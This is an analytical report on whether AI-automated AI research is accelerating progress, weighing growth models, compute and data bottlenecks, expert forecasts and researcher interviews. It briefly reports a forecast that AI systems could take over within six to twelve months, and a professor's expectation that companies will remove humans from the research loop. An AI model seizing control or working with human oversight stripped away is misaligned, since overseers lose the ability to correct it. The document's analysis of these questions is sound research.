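Much of the evidence against acceleration would look the same if AI had made progress 20% faster. On Epoch AI's scale, where the frontier normally gains 17 points a year, a 20% speed-up would add 3.4 points after a full year. The uncertainty range for Gemini 3 Pro's score alone is almost seven points wide, so establishing such a change would take a series of models over more than a year. A doubling of the rate would add 17 extra points in a year and would be hard to miss. The steady trend up to August is therefore good evidence against an industry-wide doubling that had been going on for a year, but very weak evidence against a 20% speed-up.

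METR's time horizons are no better for detecting a small change. If progress were 20% faster, a doubling time of 109 days would shorten to about 91, but revising the task set moved the estimate from 109 to 89 days without any change in the models.

If the acceleration at Anthropic is small, much of the 1.9 came from catching up with rivals, from a large training run at Mythos or from the dating of unreleased models. These effects are temporary, so the estimate should drift down towards 1 as Anthropic adds new models to its index, and the company should stay about level with its competitors once it has caught up. If Anthropic really is making two years' progress in one and its competitors are not, its lead should grow every month.

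Researchers may work faster for months before their ideas reach a finished model, and the public may wait months more for its release. If research sped up in the summer of 2026, as Amodei says, and the total delay is six months, the public indices would show nothing until early 2027. Epoch AI's August reading would have been flat whether or not research had sped up. The first signs would appear in measures of how the work gets done and then in the scores of unreleased models, and Anthropic's figures show both.

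Google's figures so far show agents writing more of the code while the index stays on its trend. That is equally consistent with Google being some months behind Anthropic in its use of AI and with something other than coding limiting its progress. The models that follow Argon should help show which explanation is right. If Google's use of agents keeps growing and the next two or three models fall back to the old trend, a delay will be a weak explanation. If they stay above it, Google will need to show that compute grew fast enough to explain all of them.

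## Would AI-assisted research compound, or run into limits?

Progress at Anthropic sped up in 2026, and it could keep accelerating or settle at a higher speed. Economists have a simple model of research that shows what determines the outcome.

In this model, *A* is software efficiency, meaning how much AI developers can achieve with a given amount of compute. By 2026, training a model as good as GPT-2, a language model from 2019, took about 700 times less compute than it had seven years earlier, according to Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. *R* is research input, meaning everything that goes into finding better methods. Efficiency then improves at this speed:

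d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1 − *b*) × *R*^*a*

Dividing by *A* gives the growth rate, *R*^*a* / *A*^*b*.

The number *a* measures the returns to doing more research at once. It is usually below 1 because teams duplicate each other's work. If *a* is 0.6, doubling *R* makes progress about 1.5 times as fast (2^0.6). The number *b* measures how much harder ideas become to find as *A* grows. If *b* is 0.5 and research input stays the same, each doubling of *A* takes 41% longer than the one before, so companies have to keep expanding research to keep progress steady. If they double *R* only once, progress speeds up, then slows to its original rate by the time *A* has doubled *a*/*b* times.

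Now suppose AI does all the research and the stock of chips is fixed. Doubling software efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so *R* grows in proportion to *A*. Each doubling of research produces *a*/*b* doublings of efficiency, and each of those doubles the research again. The growth rate becomes *A*^(*a* − *b*), which rises over time only if *a*/*b* is greater than 1.

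If *b* is 0.5, each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last when *a* is 0.6, and about 7% more when *a* is 0.4. The table's figures are for a first doubling that takes a year.

| Doubling of *A* | Time taken if *a* = 0.6 | Time taken if *a* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 11.2 months | 12.9 months |
| 3rd | 10.4 months | 13.8 months |
| 11th | 6 months | 24 months |

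The first ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, take about 7.5 years in the accelerating case and 14 in the other. The early doublings look much alike in both cases, so it could take years to tell which case applies.

If the doublings kept getting shorter forever, efficiency would in theory become infinite after about 15 years. But *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), points out that in finite systems, friction usually slows such growth long before it reaches infinity, producing an S-shaped curve. Nobody knows where the slowdown would begin for AI research.

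### How large are the returns to research?

If growth has been steady, *R*^*a* and *A*^*b* must have grown equally fast, so *a*/*b* equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. Researchers can try to measure both rates. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency and research input each roughly triple every year, which puts the ratio at about 1, on the boundary.

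But estimates of efficiency growth vary widely. The table uses estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected and keeps their assumption that research input triples every year.

| What the estimate covers | Growth in efficiency per year | Implied *a*/*b* |
|---|---|---|
| First stage of training, small models | 1.5 times | 0.37 |
| First stage of training, frontier-sized models | 2.5 times | 0.83 |
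| First stage of training, another estimate | 3 times | 1.0 |
| Whole process of building a model | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| Whole process, another estimate | 10 times | 2.1 |

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a similar range for this ratio, with a central estimate of 1.07 and a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

The difference between small and frontier-sized models makes it hard to apply these figures to a fixed stock of chips, because it suggests that some new methods help only in large training runs. In the most extreme case, better methods would raise capability only up to a limit set by the size of the training runs, and capability would then stall until the company had more chips. Cunningham and colleagues mention the more hopeful explanation that researchers developed methods for large models because companies kept making their models larger.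 With a fixed stock of chips, researchers would have a reason to look for methods that work on a smaller scale.

### The compute bottleneck

AI researchers also need compute for their experiments. If labour and compute are complements, so that more of one is of little use without more of the other, extra AI labour raises research input only up to a ceiling. With equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, research input is:

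*R* = 2 / (1/labour + 1/compute)

Both inputs start at 1, so *R* is also 1. Ten times as much labour raises *R* to 1.8, and unlimited labour raises it to 2. If *a* is 0.6, doubling *R* makes progress 1.5 times as fast at first, but even that gain fades as ideas get harder to find.

The ceiling depends heavily on the elasticity. This table gives research input as a multiple of its starting level, again with equal weights and fixed compute.

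| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No ceiling |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made a first attempt to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and staff at frontier companies. They gathered figures on staff, wages, compute and chip rental prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, for a total of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over that time, and the companies used far more compute per employee, as expected if compute can easily replace people. The estimated elasticity is 2.58, which means compute and staff are good substitutes.

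Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity near zero would make people and large experiments almost perfect complements.

The results disagree because frontier models grew faster than compute became cheaper. If the price of a computation falls to a tenth but a frontier model needs a hundred times as many computations, a frontier-sized experiment costs ten times as much. Companies shifted their spending from staff towards compute over the period. If they were buying raw compute, which was getting cheaper, they were substituting it for staff. If they were buying frontier-sized experiments, whose price was rising faster than wages, they kept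 paying because staff could not replace the experiments.

The data can't settle which description is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. A different ratio wouldn't affect their estimates if it were constant. If it changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, and the one based on experiments could be badly wrong, because the assumption amounts to holding the number of frontier experiments constant. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 and final training runs 10%. That is a ratio of nine to one rather than one to three, though the definitions may differ.

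The high estimate also depends on how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculated them differently, it dropped from 2.58 to 0.89, just low enough to indicate complements. They call the results qualitatively similar, but in their theory it matters whether the elasticity is above or below 1. Below 1, fully automated research on fixed chips keeps accelerating only if ideas get easier to find, which they consider fairly implausible. At exactly 1, with equal weights, it keeps accelerating only if *a*/*b* exceeds 2. In practice, an elasticity of 0.89 would still leave plenty of room, since with equal weights the ceiling would be more than 300 times the starting level.

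There is some direct evidence that better thinking can replace compute. In the experiments on research taste described earlier, Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much compute as the best human expert to reach the same result. Researchers can also learn from small experiments. If a run a thousandth the size of a frontier training run is equally informative, a company can do a thousand times as many with the same compute. But this raises the limit that compute places on research only once. To keep raising it, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones.

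An elasticity of 0.5 or less would therefore stop an acceleration almost as soon as it began. At 0.8 or 0.9, AI labour could multiply research input many times over before the bottleneck limited further acceleration.

### If AI does only part of the research

People still do some of the research at AI companies today. According to Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, when AI does only part of the research in any field, the speed-up depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how severely the remaining tasks hold up the rest (Jones 2025).

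Tadepalli's model gives the most that research input can rise if AI labour on the automated tasks is unlimited:

ceiling = 1 / (1 − automated share)^(1/(1 − elasticity))

The elasticity measures how well one research task can substitute for another. If it is zero, the formula reduces to Amdahl's law, and automating half the tasks at most doubles research input. If it is 0.5, automating half the tasks increases research input at most 4-fold, and automating 90% increases it at most 100-fold.

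If the automated share then stops growing, progress speeds up only once. For example, with a ceiling of 4 and the same *a* and *b* as before (0.6 and 0.5), progress becomes about 2.3 times as fast. Unless the company adds more people, progress slows to its old speed by the time software efficiency has doubled about two and a half times.

Partly automated research can sustain an acceleration if AI keeps taking over new tasks. Tadepalli shows that this requires AI to improve in two ways. It has to become capable of more tasks, which raises the limit on how much it can speed up research, and it has to become more efficient, so that the same chips supply enough AI labour to approach that limit. Fast progress in one can't make up for slow progress in the other. For example, a company whose AI can do nearly every task still gains little if it has only enough chips to run a few copies.

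He estimates that each doubling of cumulative research raises the ceiling by 3.45 doublings, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The corresponding figure for efficiency is 1.07, as given above. Both figures need to exceed 1, and they did in 49% of his simulations. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations.

The 3.45 is probably too high. Tadepalli derives it from METR's time horizons, which mostly reflect tasks that a program can check, and AI may take over the choice of research problems much more slowly. He also leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments or training. So the 49% is better read as a sign of how close the central estimates are to the boundary than as the probability of an intelligence explosion.

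Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model a larger system in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* and explain the results for general readers in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. In their model, AI also speeds up research on chips and other technologies, and the extra income it generates pays for more chips. They find that automating 13% of tasks in every part of the economy would be enough for growth to keep accelerating, and automating 8% would double the growth rate. Automating a task in chip research has about ten times as much effect as automating one in the production of ordinary goods.

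The 13% is so low partly because Davidson and colleagues set the elasticity between tasks at 1, so tasks only people can do never cap output. Even at the same elasticity, software research on its own would need far more automation. A constant automated share would have to exceed *b*/*a*, which is 83% when *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.5. In their model, reinvested gains from the wider economy make up the difference.

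Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks matter in reality, but argue that growth can still accelerate if AI takes over new tasks fast enough, which is close to Tadepalli's conclusion. They also warn that just above the threshold, the acceleration might take many decades to become dramatic. One simulation leaves out bottlenecks and assumes that AI does all software research and 5% of the work elsewhere. Under those assumptions, output becomes infinite within six years.

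### Measuring the strength of the loop

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) describes the feedback with a reproduction number, like the one used for infections. The number depends on how much an improvement in AI raises research productivity, how much of that gain survives testing and integration into the next system, and how much harder the next improvement has become. Gains grow from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1. In the simple model, the number for fully automated research is *a*/*b* times the share of the gain that survives. If *a*/*b* is 1.2 but a quarter of the gain is lost, the reproduction number is 0.9 and gains shrink with each cycle.

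Cunningham and colleagues provide enough data for a rough estimate of the reproduction number. In their calibration, each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index has to raise research productivity by at least 15% for the acceleration to sustain itself. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any uplift. If Anthropic's researchers became four times as productive between those two models, as they said in the company's poll, each point added about 9%. Dividing this by the 15% threshold gives a reproduction number of a little under 0.6. With a more realistic uplift of 2.5 times, it is about 0.4.

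A number below 1 can still speed up progress substantially. At 0.56, each gain produces another 56% as large, and the whole series adds up to about 2.3 times the first gain. If staff and chips keep growing as before, progress would eventually become about 2.3 times as fast as it would be without the feedback, and stay at that speed. Anthropic could therefore have roughly doubled its pace, as METR found, without a self-sustaining loop.

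This estimate is an average over more than a year, and the latest models may have helped far more than the earlier ones. If uplift rose from 2 to 4 over the last four points, each of those points added about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think that the return has been rising. The threshold is also uncertain, because they assume that *a*/*b* is 1. If efficiency has grown tenfold a year, the threshold falls to about 7%, and even the average return would exceed it. On balance, the evidence suggests that the loop does not yet sustain itself, but modest errors in these estimates would be enough to reverse that conclusion.

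The speed of progress also doesn't show whether the reproduction number is above 1. Burtsev shows that extra staff and chips can make progress very fast without raising the number, while a loop that has just passed 1 may at first look like ordinary acceleration. The number may also drop back below 1. In one of his scenarios, it rises slightly above 1 and falls back well before AI reaches human level, but this short episode still helps cut the time from human-level AI to superintelligence from 72 years to 12. These figures are not forecasts, because Burtsev chose the scenario's values to illustrate the mechanism. The number falls because the model has a fixed stock of ideas to find, and a major discovery could raise it above 1 again.

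An industry can pass the threshold for self-sustaining improvement before any single company does. Suppose each gain at one company leads to a further gain there that is 0.7 times as large and, through published papers or shared tools, to a gain at its rival that is 0.4 times as large. If the same is true of gains at the rival, neither company could sustain the process alone, but each gain leads to further gains across the two companies that total 1.1 times its size.

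### Coordination and training time

In all of these models, a company can benefit from any number of AI researchers. Trammell (2026) doubts this in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. He compares AI research to improving a robot factory. No number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, make and test one change before starting on the next. He argues that a company can divide research among only so many workers at any given time, and that it has to invent better ways of coordinating them before it can use more.

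If coordination improves as quickly as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual conclusions hold. If it improves somewhat more slowly, the explosion is slower. If it lags too far behind, automation raises the growth rate but does not keep raising it.

Trammell notes that AI systems doing research should be easier to coordinate than people, since copies can share code and results without years of training. Trammell also notes that these systems may become smarter as well as more numerous. But copies of one model tend to produce similar ideas, as Anthropic's agents did in the weak-to-strong study.

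Training also takes time. Many of its steps have to wait for earlier ones, and adding more chips can't shorten that sequence, although faster chips can. This limits how quickly gains can compound. If an improvement takes half a year to lead to better research and the reproduction number is 1.2, the gain grows by at most 20% every half-year, however many researchers there are. At that rate, it would take more than six years to grow tenfold.

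Some improvements don't need a new model. In the experiment at Weco AI, Srikanth and colleagues let the system change only the code around a model, and it completed a rewrite about every two hours. This kind of loop could run many times between training runs. But while the system accepted two of its seven improvements within the first six rewrites, each of the other five took between eight and 22 more. Ideas apparently became harder to find there too, though a single run is weak evidence.

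### Evaluation and data

In the same experiment, testing each rewrite cost far more than proposing it. The comparison between the improved agent and Weco's human-built editor was inconclusive because results varied randomly and further runs were expensive. If AI makes ideas easy to generate but each one still needs an expensive test, testing limits how fast research can move.

One reply is that AI can also help with the testing. People can stay involved too. In Burtsev's model, a laboratory with many human reviewers can still pass on most of the gain if the reviewers work efficiently, while a fully autonomous system may pass on little if its results fail the tests.

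A more lasting difficulty is that AI helps most where results are easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues show how this could produce a growth spurt that soon ends. Suppose a system depends on two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process comes to need no compute at all, the total only halves. Some processes also have a limit on how far they can improve. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

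Data could be a similar bottleneck. The researcher Beren Millidge, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, argues that most progress in algorithms is really progress in data. A company can gain only once from removing poor text from a training set. Practice environments for reinforcement learning seem easier to keep producing, and AI can help design them. Genewein and colleagues likewise expect that models could get around a shortage of good data by learning from their own actions, in simulations and in the real world.

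This reply works best for coding and mathematics, where a program can generate almost unlimited practice problems and check the answers. Tasks whose results take months to appear offer far less practice. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think AI progress is more likely to accelerate first in a narrow set of abilities, including those needed to improve algorithms, while other economically useful abilities advance more slowly.

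### More chips and better chips

The ceiling on research input discussed so far assumes a fixed amount of compute, but the world's stock of AI chips has been growing by about 3.3 times a year. AI could also help design better chips and earn the money to build more of them. *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, from the research institute Forethought, gives rough odds that each kind of feedback could sustain an acceleration by itself once AI does the research. The odds are about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production.

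These are judgements rather than measurements, but the order is plausible because building more chips directly relieves the compute bottleneck, whereas better software does so only in part. Cunningham and colleagues expect feedback through the economy to be slower than feedback through software, since factories, power plants and data centres take time to build. Local opposition is another obstacle, and led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

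An acceleration through chips would therefore probably be slower than one through software alone, but harder for a compute bottleneck to stop. If software progress began to slow, growing chip production could also speed it up again.

### Which numbers are known

The best-estimated relationship in these models is between training compute and capability. A tenfold increase in compute is associated with about 15 more points on Epoch AI's index. Outsiders also have reasonable estimates of how fast the companies' staff and the world's stock of chips have grown. They know much less about *a*/*b*, which could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 2.5 on the current evidence. The evidence barely constrains the elasticity between labour and compute or the effect of a more capable model on research input.

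Nobody outside the companies knows how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI agents. That division may have changed completely since 2024. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have been 1% or less at the start of the year. Estimates based on older data don't reflect this change.

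Fairly inexpensive studies could narrow several of these gaps. Trammell suggests giving the same research problem to larger and larger groups of agents and measuring when extra agents stop helping. Cunningham and colleagues propose experiments that randomly assign teams different amounts of AI labour and compute. If that isn't possible, they suggest asking research managers how much more progress their teams would make with twice the staff, twice the compute or both.

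The growth rate of software efficiency is the most valuable number to measure. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing it would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether a software-driven explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. AI companies could make it much easier to estimate by publishing how much compute they have used to train each model since 2024.

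## How soon do experts expect full automation, and why do they disagree?

Most published dates for the automation of AI research fall between 2027 and 2032. Part of that spread arises because forecasters are dating different events. Some mean AI that needs no people, while others mean AI that a company would rather keep than its programmers.

### What people have predicted

OpenAI has kept its target date but changed how it describes the goal. In October 2025 Pachocki said the company aimed to have a fully autonomous AI researcher that could run independent projects by March 2028, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. In June 2026 he and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that by then AI might be doing a sizeable share of the research alongside OpenAI's staff, the Chinese outlet 新智元 reported in *奥特曼押注2028* (2026). In September OpenAI described the goal as an automated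 researcher that works "under human supervision". Fortune (2026) understood this to mean a system that could set its own research questions, which is possible even if a person still has to approve them. OpenAI could therefore meet its goal without full recursive self-improvement, which it says it doesn't yet know how to reach safely.

Amodei estimated in January 2026 that AI may be one to two years from the point where one generation autonomously builds the next, which would be between January 2027 and January 2028. In the same essay, he made a separate forecast, reported in Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026), that he expects a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" within a year or two, meaning AI with Nobel-level ability in many fields. The forecasts are different because a system could be brilliant at chemistry and still need people to train its successor.

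Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of "no-human-involved AI R&D" by the end of 2028 at 60% or more in *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026), published in May. He defined this as a system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor", so the forecast could come true before any company lets a system try. In an interview for Axios' *Intelligence explosion*, he imagined telling a system to make a better version of itself and leaving it to do so.

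Clark argues mainly from benchmark trends and gives a 30% chance for 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. He therefore considers the timeline of Amodei, his own chief executive, more likely wrong than right, though Amodei said only that it "may" happen by then. If nothing of the kind has happened by the end of 2028, ForkLog reports, Clark would conclude that the current approach to AI has a deficiency that people will have to fix with a new idea.

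Thomas Kwa gives a later forecast in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a February 2026 research note that estimates when AI will be able to do more than 99% of AI R&D tasks. In his model, the share of tasks AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) grows. At the midpoint of Kwa's range, a 17-fold increase in effective compute raises the share from 50% to 73%. Four more 17-fold increases raise it to 88%, 95%, 98% and 99.3% in turn.

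Kwa starts with compute growing 2.6-fold a year and efficiency fivefold, a combined 13-fold. At that pace, going from 50% to 99% automation would take about five years. In the full model, automation speeds up the search for better software, but ideas get harder to find and compute eventually grows more slowly. The model's median date is 2032.

Kwa deliberately chose several assumptions that make the date later. For example, AI never automates 100% of the work, and the tasks left to people delay everything else. At 99%, a company would still employ researchers, each about 100 times as productive as without AI. Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model and puts little weight on the exact year. He does think that any reasonable model will give superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody chooses to slow it. Many sceptics expect progress to stall, so this won't persuade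 them.

The AI Futures Project forecasts a milestone it calls the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028. By the summer, he had moved it slightly earlier again.

His simplest method in the summer update extrapolates uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up coding. He estimates that uplift at the leading companies is now 2, that the amount above 1 doubles every five months, and that the milestone corresponds to an uplift of 20. Growing that amount from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the milestone in the spring of 2028. The date depends heavily on today's uplift. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from METR's second trial, as roughly a lower bound, and starting there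 would delay the milestone until about 2030.

Two other methods, one using time horizons and one using AI companies' revenue, gave similar dates. The AI Futures Project finds this encouraging, though the same people chose the parameters for all three methods. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, thought the model was too confident and gave a 20% chance that the milestone comes after January 2035. All of these dates depend on nobody slowing development.

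METR's finding in November that Anthropic had doubled its pace prompted another round of revised forecasts, which Mowshowitz (2026) collected in *Quickly, There's No Time*. The most alarming came from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Both predictions presumably depend on AI research being automated, but neither is a forecast of when that will happen.

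This table puts the main forecasts side by side. It includes one that Jeff Clune, the startup founder, gave Schlak for *Der Spiegel*.

| Forecaster and date | Outcome | When |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, January 2026 | One generation of AI autonomously builds the next | Perhaps in one to two years |
| Kwa, February 2026 | AI can do over 99% of AI R&D tasks | Median of 2032 |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | A company would rather lose its software engineers than its AI | Median of mid-2028 |
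| Clark, May 2026 | AI could build its successor with no people involved | 30% by 2027, at least 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Clune, July 2026 | A self-improving AI system | 10% within two years, 50% within five |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | An automated researcher under human supervision | Goal of March 2028 |

Kokotajlo's and Kwa's dates are compatible, because AI could replace programmers in 2028 but not automate 99% of research tasks until 2032. But Clark and Clune disagree about 2028. Clark thinks the outcome is more likely than not by the end of the year, while Clune gives it a 10% chance by about the middle of the year. The gap could be smaller if Clune means a more demanding kind of self-improvement.

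### Interviews with 25 researchers

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews conducted in August and September 2025 with the 25 researchers who agreed to take part, out of 182 invited. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left one, and nine were academics. The others came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits.

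Twenty of the 25 people interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that it would amplify every other risk. The sample favours people who already took the subject seriously, because the team found some participants by searching for papers using phrases such as "intelligence explosion" and others through personal contacts. The result therefore doesn't show that 80% of AI researchers agree.

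In their abstract, Field and colleagues report that 17 of 25 people expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. The results section gives a different count. Only 20 people gave a clear answer, of whom ten expected internal use, four expected public release, and six said it would depend on the company or the circumstances. Even adding those six to the ten gives only 16, so the 17 must come from a broader question or a looser count. Ten of 20 is the safer figure because the paper shows how the other answers divide.

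The participants who expected secrecy mostly argued that releasing a model helps competitors, or that a company short of chips would gain more by using them for its own research. Those who expected release argued that companies need the money. A startup founder said that laboratories have to raise another $20 billion every year and need to show investors growing revenue. A company could both keep its best model secret and release it, by using it internally first and selling it later. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before the model came out in April 2026, according to dates from the AI Futures Project.

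The clearest division was between company researchers and academics. Most company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement. Academics more often expected major obstacles, some of which would take conceptual breakthroughs to overcome. Only two of the 25 clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

Each group had an explanation for the other's view. Company researchers said they had seen first-hand how objections failed year after year. Academics pointed to decades of broken promises in AI, and sceptics noted that companies have investors to impress. Both workplaces also put pressure on researchers' opinions. One doctoral student said that academics who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", while participants at the companies said that firm believers tend to leave universities to join them.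 Where researchers work is therefore weak evidence of who is right. Company staff do see unreleased models and internal results, but that mostly helps them judge what AI can do now.

### Why the evidence has not settled the matter

If this were only a lack of data, the disclosures of 2026 should have brought the two sides together. At a workshop in July 2025, CSET found a deeper problem. Over a day and a half, researchers from AI companies, officials, academics and forecasters kept talking past each other because they had different pictures of how automation proceeds. CSET's report on the workshop, published in January 2026, describes four:

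- In the explosion model, AI takes over more and more of the research, each gain speeds up the next, and bottlenecks soon give way.
- In the fizzle model, AI also takes over more and more of the research, but the extra work yields too little to keep progress accelerating, and capabilities level off early.
- In the Amdahl's law model, some tasks resist automation, and people doing those tasks set the pace.
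- In the expanding pie model, progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that AI can't yet do, so people remain central even if progress is very fast.

People who hold these different views can make nearly the same predictions for years. Suppose one researcher thinks AI will eventually do all of the work, and another thinks a fifth of it will always need people. If AI's part takes no time, both expect research to go twice as fast when AI does half the work and four times as fast when it does three-quarters. They disagree only about what happens after AI reaches 80%. The second researcher expects research never to go faster than five times its original speed, while the first expects it to go ten times as fast at 90% and 100 times as fast at 99%.

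Anthropic's figures for 2026 fit all four models. Claude leads 26% of the work, which could be a stage on the way to 100%, or those tasks could simply have been the easiest to hand over. The doubled pace could be the start of an explosion or a gain that will fade. Staff also spend more of their time managing agents, which looks like the new human work in the expanding pie model, unless AI learns to manage agents too.

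Each side can also explain away results that seem to favour the other. CSET gives the example of models that struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress took this as a sign of limited intelligence, while those who expected fast progress blamed poor software tools and predicted a sudden improvement once the tools were fixed. When AI automates another group of tasks, a sceptic can reply that these were unusually easy to describe and check, so fast progress on them only means reaching the next point where progress stalls sooner.

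One milestone that Field and colleagues collected came from a company researcher, who proposed a time horizon of 40 hours. He guessed that it was about five doublings away and assumed four months per doubling, which meant the spring of 2027. By Todd's rough estimate, Mythos Preview reached it a year early. The disagreement continued because sceptics could still deny that checkable tasks, however long, represent research.

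Neither side has a strong record of prediction. In mid-2025 Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the startup Mechanize, said that AI was "very far" from doing fairly simple software engineering on its own, as Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reported. Within a year, Claude was shipping hundreds of fixes at Anthropic. But Amodei had predicted in early 2025 that AI could be writing all code within a year, and in May 2026 AI was writing a little over 80% of merged code even at his own company. The AI Futures Project judges that progress has run at 70% to 90% of the speed in *AI 2027*, the scenario it published in 2025.

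Evidence on points where the four models differ would be more useful. CSET suggests tracking whether researchers keep acquiring new tasks that are hard to automate, and how much compute companies give to experiments designed by AI rather than by people. It also ranks research skills in four levels: engineering, running experiments, having ideas and setting strategy. The time AI takes to master each level might indicate when it will master the last. In 2025 CSET knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels. Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* now covers part of the third, but strategy still lacks a good test. Full automation could follow soon after AI masters strategy, so the most informative data may arrive too late to give much warning.

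### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, regard AI as a normal technology. They compare it to electricity or the internet, which changed the world greatly but took decades to do so because people and organisations had to adapt. CSET took its diagrams of the Amdahl's law and expanding pie models from Kapoor.

On this view, an engineer who delegates code to an agent is like one who switched from machine code to a modern programming language. Programmers have long used compilers, which translate their code for the machine, to write better compilers. Software was thus improving the tools for making software, and no explosion followed. People who hold this view can accept every figure about AI-written code, and even a doubling of Anthropic's pace, because better tools have often made programmers much faster.

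Narayanan also argues, in Transformer's summary, that an AI system can reason flawlessly and still make no progress if it starts from wrong assumptions, which only information from the real world can correct. Erdil agrees that the world contains too much detail to work out by reasoning alone. CSET adds that some experiments have to happen in sequence, because each result determines what to try next. A million AI scientists could propose drugs in an afternoon, but each drug might still need months or years of laboratory work.

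Tom Davidson, who studies intelligence explosions at Forethought, doubts that this applies to AI research. AI companies build the models and produce the most relevant data, mainly examples of how people do AI research. Their experiments run on computers and often finish within hours. He takes limited compute more seriously, and calls it the strongest reason to hope that a software-driven explosion would stop early.

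Much of the normal-technology view survives Davidson's reply. AI could automate AI research early and still take decades to change hospitals and factories. CSET thinks such a lag could give governments time to respond. Its length would depend on how much data a model needs to learn an unfamiliar job. The lag might be short if automated research produced models that learn from a handful of examples, as people often can. But if every new field still required expensive data collection, even very capable automated researchers would change the wider economy slowly.

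The comparison with compilers is weaker, because a compiler never decided which compiler to build next or what would make it better, while AI already makes some decisions of this kind in small experiments. The comparison was meant to show whether AI will also make the large decisions, but it leaves that question open.

### People still set the goals and check the results

Zitong Yang, who doubts that AI can yet improve itself without people, told Schlak that a truly self-learning system would need only one instruction, to develop a superintelligence, and would work out the smaller tasks itself. People still choose those tasks and check the results, and at OpenAI they also decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

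This describes 2026, and by itself it is weak evidence about 2028. It becomes a serious objection to the forecasts if there is a reason to think the human part will last, and the interviews by Field and colleagues provide one. Fifteen of the 25 participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and many expected ideas to be the harder part. Two thought the main difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already generate plenty of both. One doctoral student added that most ideas are mediocre, a few matter enormously, and even people with decades of experience struggle to recognise those few in advance, which leaves very little to train a model on.

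A researcher at a frontier company disagreed, arguing that self-improvement needs a model that can rank its own answers, which models could not do at all until recently. He thought human time would stop being a constraint once models could do this well. Coding changed in a similar way when agents learned to run their own tests, though research directions take far longer to test than code.

Companies might also remove people before AI can match their judgement. A professor in the study expected that "the human will become the bottleneck" and that companies would do everything they could to remove it. A company that can test a hundred times as many ideas without human review might accept a lower success rate. Research with nobody in charge could then arrive on Clark's schedule even if Yang is right about what AI lacks.

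### Do the companies gain from the claim?

AI companies benefit commercially from claims about self-improvement. OpenAI published its June plan on the same day that it confidentially filed draft papers for a stock market listing, and 新智元 doubted that the timing was a coincidence. Clune's company raised more than $650 million within a few months. Axios treated Anthropic's May announcement as important news, but still called it partly "a positioning play" by a company whose brand is responsibility.

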